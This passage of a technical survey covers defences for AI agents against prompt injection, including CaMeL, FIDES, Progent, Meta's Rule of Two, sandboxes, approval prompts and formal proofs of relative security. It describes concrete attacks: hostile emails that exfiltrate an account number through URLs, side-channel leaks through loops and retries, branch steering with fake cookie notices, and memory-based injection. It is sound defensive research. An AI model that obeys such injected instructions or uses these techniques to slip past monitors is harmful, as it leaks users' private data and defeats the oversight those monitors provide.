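Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs with three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the planner's mark, the policy blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when nobody has tampered with the file. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. Tags can record that the payment details came from the file, but they can't show whether the agent should pay when the user has asked it to obey the file.

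These banking tests also help show how much protection comes from the plan and how much from the tags. AgentDojo pairs the 16 tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file access that a sensible program for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the program in advance is normally enough, provided the program is narrow. In the one exception, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then determine which tool ran, and two attacks succeeded while the policies were off.

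Results on AgentDojo's attacks have also become weak evidence about security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 949 attacked tasks from a multi-agent version of the benchmark. With no defence except the model's own training, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, and Claude Fable 5 fell for 1.5%. Adaptive attackers succeed far more often against recent models, so an attack success rate near zero on this benchmark can't distinguish a strong design from a well-trained model. The case for CaMeL rests mainly on its structure, which prevents any email from adding a tool call to the program.

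### Leaks around the tags

Tags follow data through a program, but the program's behaviour can also reveal private data. Security engineers call this a side channel. Suppose the assistant opens a restaurant's page once for each free evening in the user's calendar. Each request looks harmless, but whoever runs the site can count the visits to learn how many evenings are free.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes this loop-counting leak and two others. A program may fail only when a secret has a certain value, or take longer for some values than for others, so anyone who can observe the error or the running time learns something about the secret. The paper proposes limiting or combining repeated calls, treating errors as ordinary results, and padding sensitive operations to a constant duration. It also suggests a strict mode, in which any loop whose length depends on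 private data needs the user's approval to change anything outside the program.

Garby and colleagues found further leaks in the way CaMeL's interpreter assigns tags. If a program sends an email only when the user's bank balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email, because sending it would reveal the balance. But in a simplified version of their example, the program does the same thing indirectly. It sets a flag to true, changes the flag to false if the balance is low, and sends the email if the flag is still true. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never tags the flag as private. CaMeL therefore allows the email, and its recipient learns that the balance is high.

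Retries can also leak private data. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks what the loop reveals. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that data. Twenty-seven well-chosen questions are enough to determine an eight-digit account number. Garby and colleagues also noticed that inserting an untrusted value into text can make the value count as trusted. This mistake matters for an assistant that builds emails from templates.

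An outsider can't write the program, so they can exploit these leaks only if the privileged model writes one with the right flaw. It might do so in response to an innocent request, as in the restaurant example. The leaks are therefore harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, but because of them, CaMeL's tags can't guarantee that private data never gets out. In Randori, the retry loop runs inside the language that tracks the tags.

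### When one agent instructs another

Developers sometimes divide an assistant into several agents, such as one for mail and one for the calendar, with an orchestrator that instructs them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in every agent doesn't secure the whole system. In their test, a user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

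The orchestrator's privileged model never received that instruction, but its program inserted the summary, which still contained the instruction, into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its own program.

Their remedy splits each request between agents into a message that the receiving agent's planner reads and a set of values that the planner can use only by name. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the two-part requests. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show much by itself, but every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had crossed between agents in this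 way.

### Tasks that need reading first

The main objection to all these designs is that many tasks can't be planned before the assistant has read anything. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to chart last week's sales. Its program calls a billing service at an address that no longer works. An ordinary agent would look up the new address in the service's documentation and use it, but an agent with a fixed program fails. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each test failure determines what the programmer should look at next.

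By Xiang and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. A design that failed all six would lose about six percentage points, so CaMeL's score of 77% doesn't show how it would perform where such tasks are common.

Tests on other tasks suggest a larger drop in performance. On 112 industrial tasks that required several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off all security policies, so the loss came from the separation itself. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program used without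 detecting the substitution. The planner also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because it has to write the code that handles a result before the tool returns it.

A program can include branches for problems its author expects. It might try a second address if the first fails, or offer another day if the calendar is full. But nobody can list every error in advance. Branches also give an attacker some influence, because untrusted data can determine which one the program takes.

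Xiang and colleagues propose letting the agent revise its plan and using a model to judge whether each revision serves the user's task. The judge would see a structured description of the change but not the text that prompted it, which gives an attacker less room to mislead it. They accept that this gives up a complete guarantee, and they argue for the design without presenting test results. Other designs have no fixed plan and check each tool call against a set of rules.

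The mail assistant can't turn a request such as "do whatever the school is asking for" into a fixed program, because the actions depend on the email. It could instead summarise the email and stop. If the user then asks it to put the parents' evening in the calendar, that new request is trusted input, and the privileged model can plan from it. A misleading summary could still trick the user into making a bad request, but the email can't trigger an action directly. The drawback is an extra exchange with the user, on tasks that people would most like to hand over entirely.

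### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Planning in advance seems especially hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this work. Their privileged model writes one large program with branches for the situations it expects. At each stage, the program calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. The answer to a yes-or-no question about that description, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, determines which branch the interpreter takes. The privileged model never sees the screen or the answers.

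These programs are much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches compared with about five and four. Roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that don't run in any given execution. Even so, the method used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Fides, a related design that calls the planner again after every action but hides the tool results from it, used 29.6 times as many.

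The loss in completed tasks is larger. Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. On the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 28.4% at the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. Their claim to retain up to 57% of performance comes from the five-attempt figure, which, like any pass@k score, reflects practical performance only if someone can pick the best attempt. The 28.4% figure probably exaggerates the loss a little, because the agent without isolation wouldn't solve all 109 tasks again on a second run either.

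The reported improvement for UI-TARS, a small open-weight model, also depends on the number of attempts. It scored 24.4% on the full benchmark without isolation and 29.0% with isolation over three attempts. Counted the same way, its score with isolation on one attempt is about 22%. Isolation therefore seems to lower this model's score a little and stronger agents' scores a good deal more. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model, so newer planners may well narrow the gap.

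An attacker still can't add an action to the program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement on a web page contains a fake cookie notice. Most programs include a routine for closing cookie notices, so the vision model finds the fake one and the agent clicks on it, which opens the attacker's site.

The researchers tried two extra checks. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped the attack when the code identified the banner as an advertisement, but other kinds of banner got through. Asking other models to verify the click also failed, because they struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without blocking harmless clicks. A second attack evaded both checks by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model gave a plausible reason for clicking on it.

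Steering an agent through a bank transfer would be harder than getting it to close a notice, because the attacker would have to fool the vision model several times in a way that fits the program. But policies like CaMeL's offer little help when the agent acts by clicking. A policy can check an email's recipient when the program passes it to a mail tool as a named argument, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same click could delete a message or send one. The designer of the mail assistant should therefore connect it to the mail server through a mail tool, even if a model could operate the user's webmail page.

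## Limiting what each action may do

A runtime monitor is ordinary software that allows or denies every tool call by fixed rules. It doesn't need a plan made in advance, so it also suits assistants that decide each step as they go.

### What makes a monitor trustworthy

Narisetty and colleagues take three requirements for the monitor from J. P. Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every access, be impossible for attackers to tamper with, and be small enough to verify.

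Checking every access is hard. If the mail assistant can also run code, that code could connect to a mail server directly and bypass any rule on the mail tool. The monitor also has to check calls whose meaning is clear, and a browser agent's clicks are not clear enough. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests those clicks produce.

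To prevent tampering, the designer has to make sure the assistant cannot change the rules that limit it. An assistant that can edit files, for instance, must not be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues list tamper resistance among the principles violated in an attack on the coding agent Amp that let the attacker run arbitrary commands.

The monitor needs to be verifiable, which is a reason not to use an LLM for it. Nobody can prove that an LLM monitor, like an LLM judge, will always enforce the policy, whereas people can read and test a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

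### Least privilege for the mail assistant

The principle of least privilege is to give each task only the permissions it needs. To summarise the inbox, the assistant has to read mail and show text to the user. To answer a meeting request, it has to read the request, look up one day in the calendar and send one message to the person who asked. Neither task requires fetching a web page, but the user might separately ask the assistant to read one. Three rules cover sending and fetching:

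```
1. allow send_email when
     the user asked to answer a meeting request
     and recipient = the verified sender of that request
     and cc, bcc and attachments are empty
2. forbid send_email when
     the body contains a link or the account number
3. allow fetch_page when
     url = an address the user typed in this request
```

The monitor denies any call to these two tools that no rule allows. The mail server supplies the verified sender, so the model can't choose the recipient. If a hostile email makes the model request the attacker's page with the account number in the URL, rule 3 doesn't match and the monitor denies the call. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly recommends that a travel assistant not visit URLs it has constructed itself.

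The permissions an agent needs change with the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. The designer could clear the agent's context and start again with new permissions, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Otherwise, someone or something must choose the new permissions while untrusted text is still in the context.

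### Progent checks tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that enforces rules of this kind. Each rule specifies a tool, an effect (allow or forbid) and conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value or a text pattern. It also specifies a fallback for blocked calls: stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so the model can try something else. The monitor applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

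An LLM drafts the rules because nobody can write them by hand for every possible request. It bases the first draft only on the list of tools and the user's request. As the agent works, the LLM can propose changes based on what the tools return. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, which requires three more tools. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the LLM might propose allowing that too.

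Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, the solver tests whether

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, such as restricting Slack messages to the user's own account. A change that adds permissions, such as allowing mail to an outsider, needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, however badly an email misleads the LLM. The proof doesn't establish that the initial rules were right, or that whoever approves changes will refuse the bad ones.

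*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on its rules being correct and complete. Progent has tools that check the rules' types and look for overlapping conditions, but a rule can pass both checks and still allow too much.

An attacker can also work within the rules. Suppose the attacker sends the meeting request and asks the assistant to confirm the account number, spelled out in words. The attacker is the verified sender, so rule 1 allows the reply. Rule 2 doesn't block it because the account number isn't written in digits. The designer could add a pattern for number words, but the attacker could then ask for the digits in reverse or in another language.

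### FIDES checks where data came from

FIDES, a design by researchers at Microsoft, can stop this attack because it attaches labels to the data, much as CaMeL attaches tags. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether the data is trusted and another for who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

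readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Anything the model writes gets the combined labels of everything in its context, since nobody can tell which parts influenced the output. If only the user may read an account number, only the user may read what the model writes after seeing it, even if the model spells the number out in words.

The monitor checks these labels at each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and the action's arguments are trusted. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

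An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under the first policy, because reading a single email makes its context untrusted. FIDES therefore follows the dual-LLM pattern, hiding untrusted results from the planner and letting it ask a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so the designer can decide how much influence to accept from untrusted data. For example, a yes or no about whether an email contains a meeting request carries at most one bit, and the designer may accept that as a basis for creating a calendar event.

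To compare the two mechanisms on the mail assistant, suppose the designer using FIDES requires that the recipient and the decision to send be trusted, but not the message body. The verified sender counts as trusted. The calendar software marks the free times on the requested day as readable by that sender, because the confidentiality policy would otherwise block every reply.

| What happens | The three rules, enforced by Progent | The labels in FIDES |
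|---|---|---|
| An email tells the assistant to fetch a page with the account number in the URL | Stop it, because the user didn't type the URL | Stop it, because the site's owner may not read the number |
| An attacker on the thread adds a different reply address | Stop it, because the address is not the verified sender's | Stop it, because the address is untrusted |
| The attacker sends the meeting request and asks for the account number in words | Miss it | Stop it, because the attacker may not read the number |
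| An outsider sends a separate meeting request for every day of the month | Miss it | Miss it |
| An email makes the summary misleading | Miss it | Miss it, but mark the summary as untrusted |

In the fourth case, each reply is legitimate, but together they reveal the user's free times for the whole month. Limiting the number of replies to each sender would help. To enforce that limit, the monitor would have to remember earlier calls, which Costa and colleagues consider a straightforward extension.

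Private information can also leak through the choice of action. Suppose the user tells the assistant to accept an invitation unless it clashes with a medical appointment. An organiser who knows about this instruction can infer the appointment from a refusal, even one that contains no private text. FIDES controls direct copying of data but does not prevent this kind of inference. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing it would essentially mean banning every call with publicly visible effects after any call that might read private data. Their guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or message size.

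The protection depends on the exact policy as well as the labels. In their benchmark, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for sending mail, which accepts a message if its recipients are allowed to read it or if the decision to send was trusted. The policy doesn't check whether the recipient's address is trusted, so it would accept a reply to the attacker's address if the planner decided to send the reply before anyone read the thread.

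### What the tests show

When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks. To imitate a careless user, they automatically approved every request for new permissions. The proof about approval offers no protection when the user approves everything, so the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. With the initial rules and no updates, the rate was 2.5%. They also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

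On the same benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on, after Costa and colleagues manually discounted three that the benchmark counted as successes. The zero is partly due to how they set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a designer working with a real inbox doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

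Their task completion results are more informative. With OpenAI's o1 model and no attacks, an ordinary agent without policies completed 70.0% of the office tasks, such as mail and calendar work. Adding only labels and policies reduced this to 48.0%, but FIDES reached 64.5% by also hiding untrusted data. In banking, the completion rates were 96.2%, 37.5% and 56.2%, in the same order. As with CaMeL, the policies block many banking tasks that depend on instructions in a file.

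Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company that develops agent-security tools, tested Progent independently in 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. Each suite included only eight user tasks, and they ran the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step so that the rule-writing model would allow it.

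| AgentDojo suite | Attack success without Progent | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office, including mail and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard attack. This is encouraging because adaptive attacks broke all the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but this one may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try an optimised attack or one that uses only permitted tools. We also can't judge Progent from the suite most like the mail assistant, because the small model ignored the injections even without a defence.

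Under the standard attack, Progent also lowered the share of completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The loss is much larger on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more, and in which some instructions from outsiders are helpful, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but even without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. According to Li and colleagues, the rule-writing model handles large sets of tools poorly, and its mistakes accumulate until Progent blocks almost every useful tool.

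Some of Li's team also developed DRIFT, a competing defence that did better in this test and completed 30.0% of tasks with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so Progent might do better with a person approving new permissions. Still, a low attack success rate means little when the agent completes only one task in fifteen, because it is easy to protect an agent that does so little.

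### Who writes the rules and assigns the labels

The mail assistant performs only a few kinds of task, so its developer can write most of the rules by hand and test them. A general-purpose agent needs rules for requests that nobody anticipated. Progent combines handwritten rules with rules written by an LLM, and ranks the sets so that some take priority over others. For example, a company might forbid any mail containing customer records, and neither the user nor the LLM could override that rule. The LLM would then write narrower rules for the task.

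Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving the rule-writing LLM unrestricted text from tools, because an attacker can use that text to address the model directly. Progent's approval step limits the damage only if someone examines the requests. Xiang and colleagues also argue that some decisions need a person because the request is ambiguous, even when the action isn't especially risky. Deciding which emails are urgent is one example.

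Someone also has to assign the labels. For email, Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, though other people may have seen the message. A mail server can verify a sender's address, but that doesn't make the text of the message trustworthy. A calendar entry may contain private times set by the user and a description written by an outsider, so each field needs its own label.

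Costa and colleagues mention the option of relabeling a document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker's document got past the detector, it would be labeled trusted too.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposes a simpler test that looks at the assistant's abilities as a whole. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working on its own should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

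- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

To steal private data through an agent, an attacker needs it to read hostile text, access the data and send it out. An agent that needs all three abilities should have human supervision or another reliable check.

The mail assistant as first described has all three. Removing A would mean reading mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, which helps until someone takes over a friend's account. Removing B would leave an assistant that can't see the user's own inbox. Removing C works for the inbox summary, which needs no outgoing tools. For the meeting reply, Meta would accept either limiting mail to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

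An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the open web, then permanently give up outside communication before opening private files. It would then have read untrusted text and gained access to private data, but it could no longer send that data out.

The rule is easy to apply and needs no labels, so a designer can use it on the first day of a project. It is also blunt, because it treats an agent that reads one private calendar entry the same as one that reads everything. FIDES applies a similar test to each tool call, which allows more tasks but requires accurate labels. Meta adds that its rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer, and doesn't replace least privilege.

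### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. If a tool call bypasses the monitor, the sandbox still limits what the call can reach. This matters when Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, because it then can't check tools built into the agent.

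For a research assistant that browses the web, Meta suggests a sandboxed browser without the user's saved logins. A hostile page could still mislead the assistant but couldn't get it to open the user's bank account. The designer of the mail assistant could similarly run its page-fetching tool in a process with no access to the inbox, calendar or account number.

Network limits restrict which outside addresses a program can contact. If the mail assistant can connect only to the user's mail and calendar servers, it can't send the account number to the attacker's website. But it can still email the number to the attacker through the mail server. A network limit can't distinguish that message from a legitimate reply, so the designer still needs the rule on recipients.

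OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a specific task. If the mail assistant's credential for the inbox summary grants read access only, the mail server will block any attempt to send a message even if the monitor fails, because the server checks permissions outside the assistant.

### Asking a person to approve

If no rule can settle whether an action is acceptable, the assistant can ask its user, but how much this protects the user depends heavily on what they approve. Suppose the user allows the assistant to send mail while answering a colleague on Monday. If that permission stays in force, a hostile email on Tuesday can cause the assistant to send the account number to an outsider. Approving only a particular recipient would prevent mail to that outsider, but the message could still contain anything. The user can control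 both the recipient and the content only by approving the exact message.

Exact approval works only if the software sends the message the user saw. If the model rewrites the message after approval, the new version may differ. The software should therefore store the approved draft, send that copy, and require new approval for any edit. The approval screen should show the full address and every link, since a familiar display name can hide an unfamiliar address.

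Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits what goes out by email, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted path.

People also stop reading approval prompts that are nearly always harmless. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail, though neither measured how quickly attention declines. Suppose the assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is hostile. The user will see a hostile request about once every 50 days. If by then they read only one request in ten and approve the rest unread, they will probably approve the hostile one.

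Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval, and that the attack success rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission. This is close to a best case because they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would reject any malicious address. AgentDojo also has few tasks that require new permissions mid-task, so a busier assistant would probably ask for approval more often.

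The mail assistant can save the user's attention for unusual cases. If the rules fully cover a reply to a known colleague, the assistant can send it without asking. A first message to a new address justifies showing the user the whole draft and asking for approval.

### Action limits in current products

OpenAI's guide advises companies on deploying agents and doesn't describe ChatGPT's own controls. It mainly recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. In one example, an agent asked to process invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. If the supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, a rule that checks only those arguments would allow the payment, even though the company didn't ask the agent to sign a new contract.

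The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode occupies the same position as a runtime monitor, but it is a learned model, so nobody can rule out mistakes by inspecting its rules.

Researchers at Microsoft designed FIDES and researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, but the papers don't show that Copilot or Gemini uses these designs. The difference matters because attackers have targeted released products. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse 11 cases, including one in which an attacker extracted data through Microsoft Copilot. They attribute that attack to excessive privileges, incomplete checking and insecure information flow. They identify insecure information flow and human error in an attack on OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Operator.

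A company choosing an assistant should ask the vendor which tool calls pass through deterministic checks, who can change the rules, and whether the user approves each exact message or only the use of a tool. It can test the answers by planting an instruction in a test inbox and seeing which calls the software blocks.

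## Proving properties of the software around the model

A proof about the software can cover every email an attacker might write, even though nobody can predict how the model will react to any of them. Testing the software by planting an instruction in a test inbox shows only what it does with that one email.

### Letting the model output anything

Such a proof treats the model as a box that may output any text at all. Let p(y) be the probability that the model outputs y. Let L(y) be 1 if the surrounding software would leak the account number after that output, and 0 if it wouldn't. Then

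P(leak) = Σ p(y) L(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. A test estimates this sum only for the test emails, and a new email can change the probabilities. A proof shows instead that L(y) is 0 for every y. The sum is then zero whatever the probabilities are, so the same proof covers an unlucky sample, a misread message and a successful injection.

Another approach is to model the LLM as a random process and calculate how often a bad sequence of outputs occurs. This could show that a failure is rare even when the software can't rule it out. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) doesn't take this approach, partly because the calculation requires a faithful model of the LLM's output probabilities, which vendors of closed models don't expose. Even with those probabilities, a designer would have to know which emails will arrive.

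Designers can prove less when a proof has to hold for any model output. Software controls whether a page request is sent, so such a proof can cover page requests. But the model generates the summary, and some possible outputs are bad summaries, so the proof can't show that the summary is accurate.

### Noninterference

To prove that an assistant doesn't leak, someone has to define a leak. The classic definition of security, from the early 1980s, is noninterference: what the attacker sees must not depend on the secrets. If a is everything the attacker sends, and s₁ and s₂ are two possible values of the user's private data, then

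view(a, s₁) = view(a, s₂)  for all a, s₁ and s₂

An assistant that summarises the inbox and sends nothing out satisfies noninterference, but one that answers meeting requests does not. Suppose a colleague asks for a meeting, and the user is free on Tuesday in one run but only on Thursday in another. The replies differ, so the colleague learns something about the calendar. This violates noninterference, even though the user wanted the colleague to have that information.

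The usual fix is a policy that lists what the assistant may release. Dongol objects that someone has to write this policy for each task, and that it doesn't isolate what an injection adds.

### Relative security

Dongol instead proposes comparing the assistant with a reference version of itself. The reference runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The assistant is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only when they could also do so using the reference, perhaps by sending a different email.

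Suppose an outsider's email says "send your calendar" instead of requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. This satisfies relative security, because the outsider could have got the same information from the reference by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to include the account number, this violates relative security, because no email would make the reference send that number.

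Relative security concerns only what an attacker can learn, not whether the assistant should have acted. The first verdict may therefore seem too lenient, since the user never authorised that reply.

The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. The Spectre attack exploited this to leak data, and researchers defined a secure processor as one that leaks nothing more than a processor running the same program in order. The version for assistants replaces running instructions early with obeying an injection.

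Relative security also lets a designer transfer limits from the reference to the assistant. If the reference can reveal only the free times on one day, a relatively secure assistant can't reveal more. The designer can therefore check the limit on the reference, where injections have no effect.

However, the basic definition misses some leaks. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess a secret code and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the assistant email the whole code. For any two codes, guessing one of them would have told them apart, so the assistant still counts as secure under the basic definition, even though a single email reveals far more than a single guess. It fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which requires the reference's inputs to be chosen without knowledge of the secrets. Dongol's results about fences meet the stricter version.

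### Where the fence goes

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools once untrusted content may have reached the model. In the inbox example, the plan looks up the account number, reads the hostile email and shows a summary.

Two runs with the same email but different account numbers are enough to prove that this assistant leaks without a fence. The attacker's server receives two different URLs, each containing that run's account number, while the reference never requests a page. The designer can use the same two runs to test the monitor. If the monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the assistant reads the email, it denies both requests and the server receives nothing.

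The model may obey an instruction at any step after reading it, so the position of the fence matters. In Dongol's three placement examples, the plan specifies when the monitor withdraws the sending tool.

| Placement | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, look up the secret, withdraw the tool | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, withdraw the tool, look up the secret | Anything already in memory, such as data from an earlier session |
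| Early | Withdraw the tool, then read the email | Nothing |

The middle position looks safe because the secret arrives after the fence. It fails because an assistant rarely starts with an empty memory.

An assistant that runs all day must eventually regain access to its tools. In another of Dongol's examples, the monitor restores the sending tool whenever the user provides a new report, even though the previous email is still in the model's context. The model then follows the instructions in that email and sends the new report to the attacker. The monitor should restore the tool only after a new session has cleared the context.

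Clearing the context isn't enough if the assistant has long-term memory. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a web page or document made the assistant store an instruction in its memory. In later conversations, that instruction made the assistant show an image whose URL contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. In Dongol's model, the attack succeeds because the fence treats stored memory as a safe part of the session. If the fence instead treats loading memory as reading untrusted content, it stops the leak.

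A limit on the number of calls can't replace a fence. Suppose the monitor allows one outgoing email per run. If the model obeys a hostile email before the planned reply goes out, its email to the attacker uses up the allowance. The attacker gets the secret, and the monitor blocks the real reply.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's fence theorem states that an assistant is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever the attacker writes, under these conditions:

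- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call.
- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each time the model obeys an injection, it makes a single tool call.
- When the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses, though the content of the call may depend on any secret.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing.
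- The run ends.

A second theorem covers assistants that run indefinitely and restore their tools only in fresh sessions. It adds the condition that the model doesn't obey injections forever, because if it did, the plan would never advance.

The proof compares the assistant with the reference step by step. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor denies it and nothing else changes, so the reference does nothing. When the assistant takes a step of the plan, the reference takes the same step. At the end, the attacker has received the same messages from both. The argument about the monitor is separate from the argument about the plan, so a designer who changes the plan doesn't have to prove anything again.

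The condition on when the model obeys is hard to guarantee in practice. An email could say "if the account number starts with 4, fetch this page", and a real model could follow it. The fence would still deny the call, so the conclusion probably holds, but Dongol leaves that case to future work.

The first condition causes more trouble for the meeting request. An injection can make the model call the mail tool, so the fence has to withdraw the tool, and the assistant then can't reply. The assistant can get round this with a fresh session. It reads the request without the mail tool, stores the requested day, clears the model's context and gets the tool back before replying.

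This design depends heavily on an injection making only one call. In one of Dongol's examples, a hostile email instead makes the assistant overwrite a value that the plan later sends, so the plan's own message contains the secret. For the mail assistant, software could accept only a valid date as the stored value. An attacker could still choose the date, but couldn't replace it with an account number.

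Dongol checked the theory and all the examples in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean. The development is about 31,600 lines long. Claude models helped write the proofs, Isabelle checked each one, and people compared the formal definitions with those in the paper.

The examples are 25 small agents, each built to isolate one mechanism. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. For example, marking untrusted text gives security only if the model is assumed to respect the marks. For eight of the ten secure agents, the verdict covers only the attacks in the example, although the fence theorems extend two of those verdicts to a wider class. The 25 verdicts therefore test the definition well but don't show how secure real assistants are.

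### What the theorem assumes about the deployment

A proof about a mathematical description applies to a product only if the product matches the description. Dongol lists seven assumptions, and a mail assistant could plausibly break any of them.

| Assumption | How the mail assistant could break it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software runs the plan | The model can skip or change a step |
| The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | A code tool connects directly to a mail server |
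| Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | The app loads the newest email before the monitor acts |
| A refused request has no effect the attacker can see | An error message goes back to the sender |
| The attacker can't see the assistant's internal steps | The summary screen loads an image from the attacker's site |
| A fresh session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A hostile note stays in long-term memory |
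| The attacker can't write to trusted sources | The plan trusts a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

Most of these assumptions can be tested or reviewed one at a time, which is easier than testing every possible email. But a product update, such as adding image previews to the summary screen, can break an assumption without changing the monitor.

The largest group of assistants that the theorem does not cover is those in which the model chooses every call. They have no plan fixed before they first read untrusted data, so there is no reference to compare them with. The simple tool loop that many developers use works this way.

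The theorem also doesn't address harmful actions that leak nothing. If an email makes the assistant delete tomorrow's meeting, the attacker may learn no secret, in which case relative security still holds. A fence that withdraws the calendar tool would block the deletion, but the designer would have to state and prove that separately.

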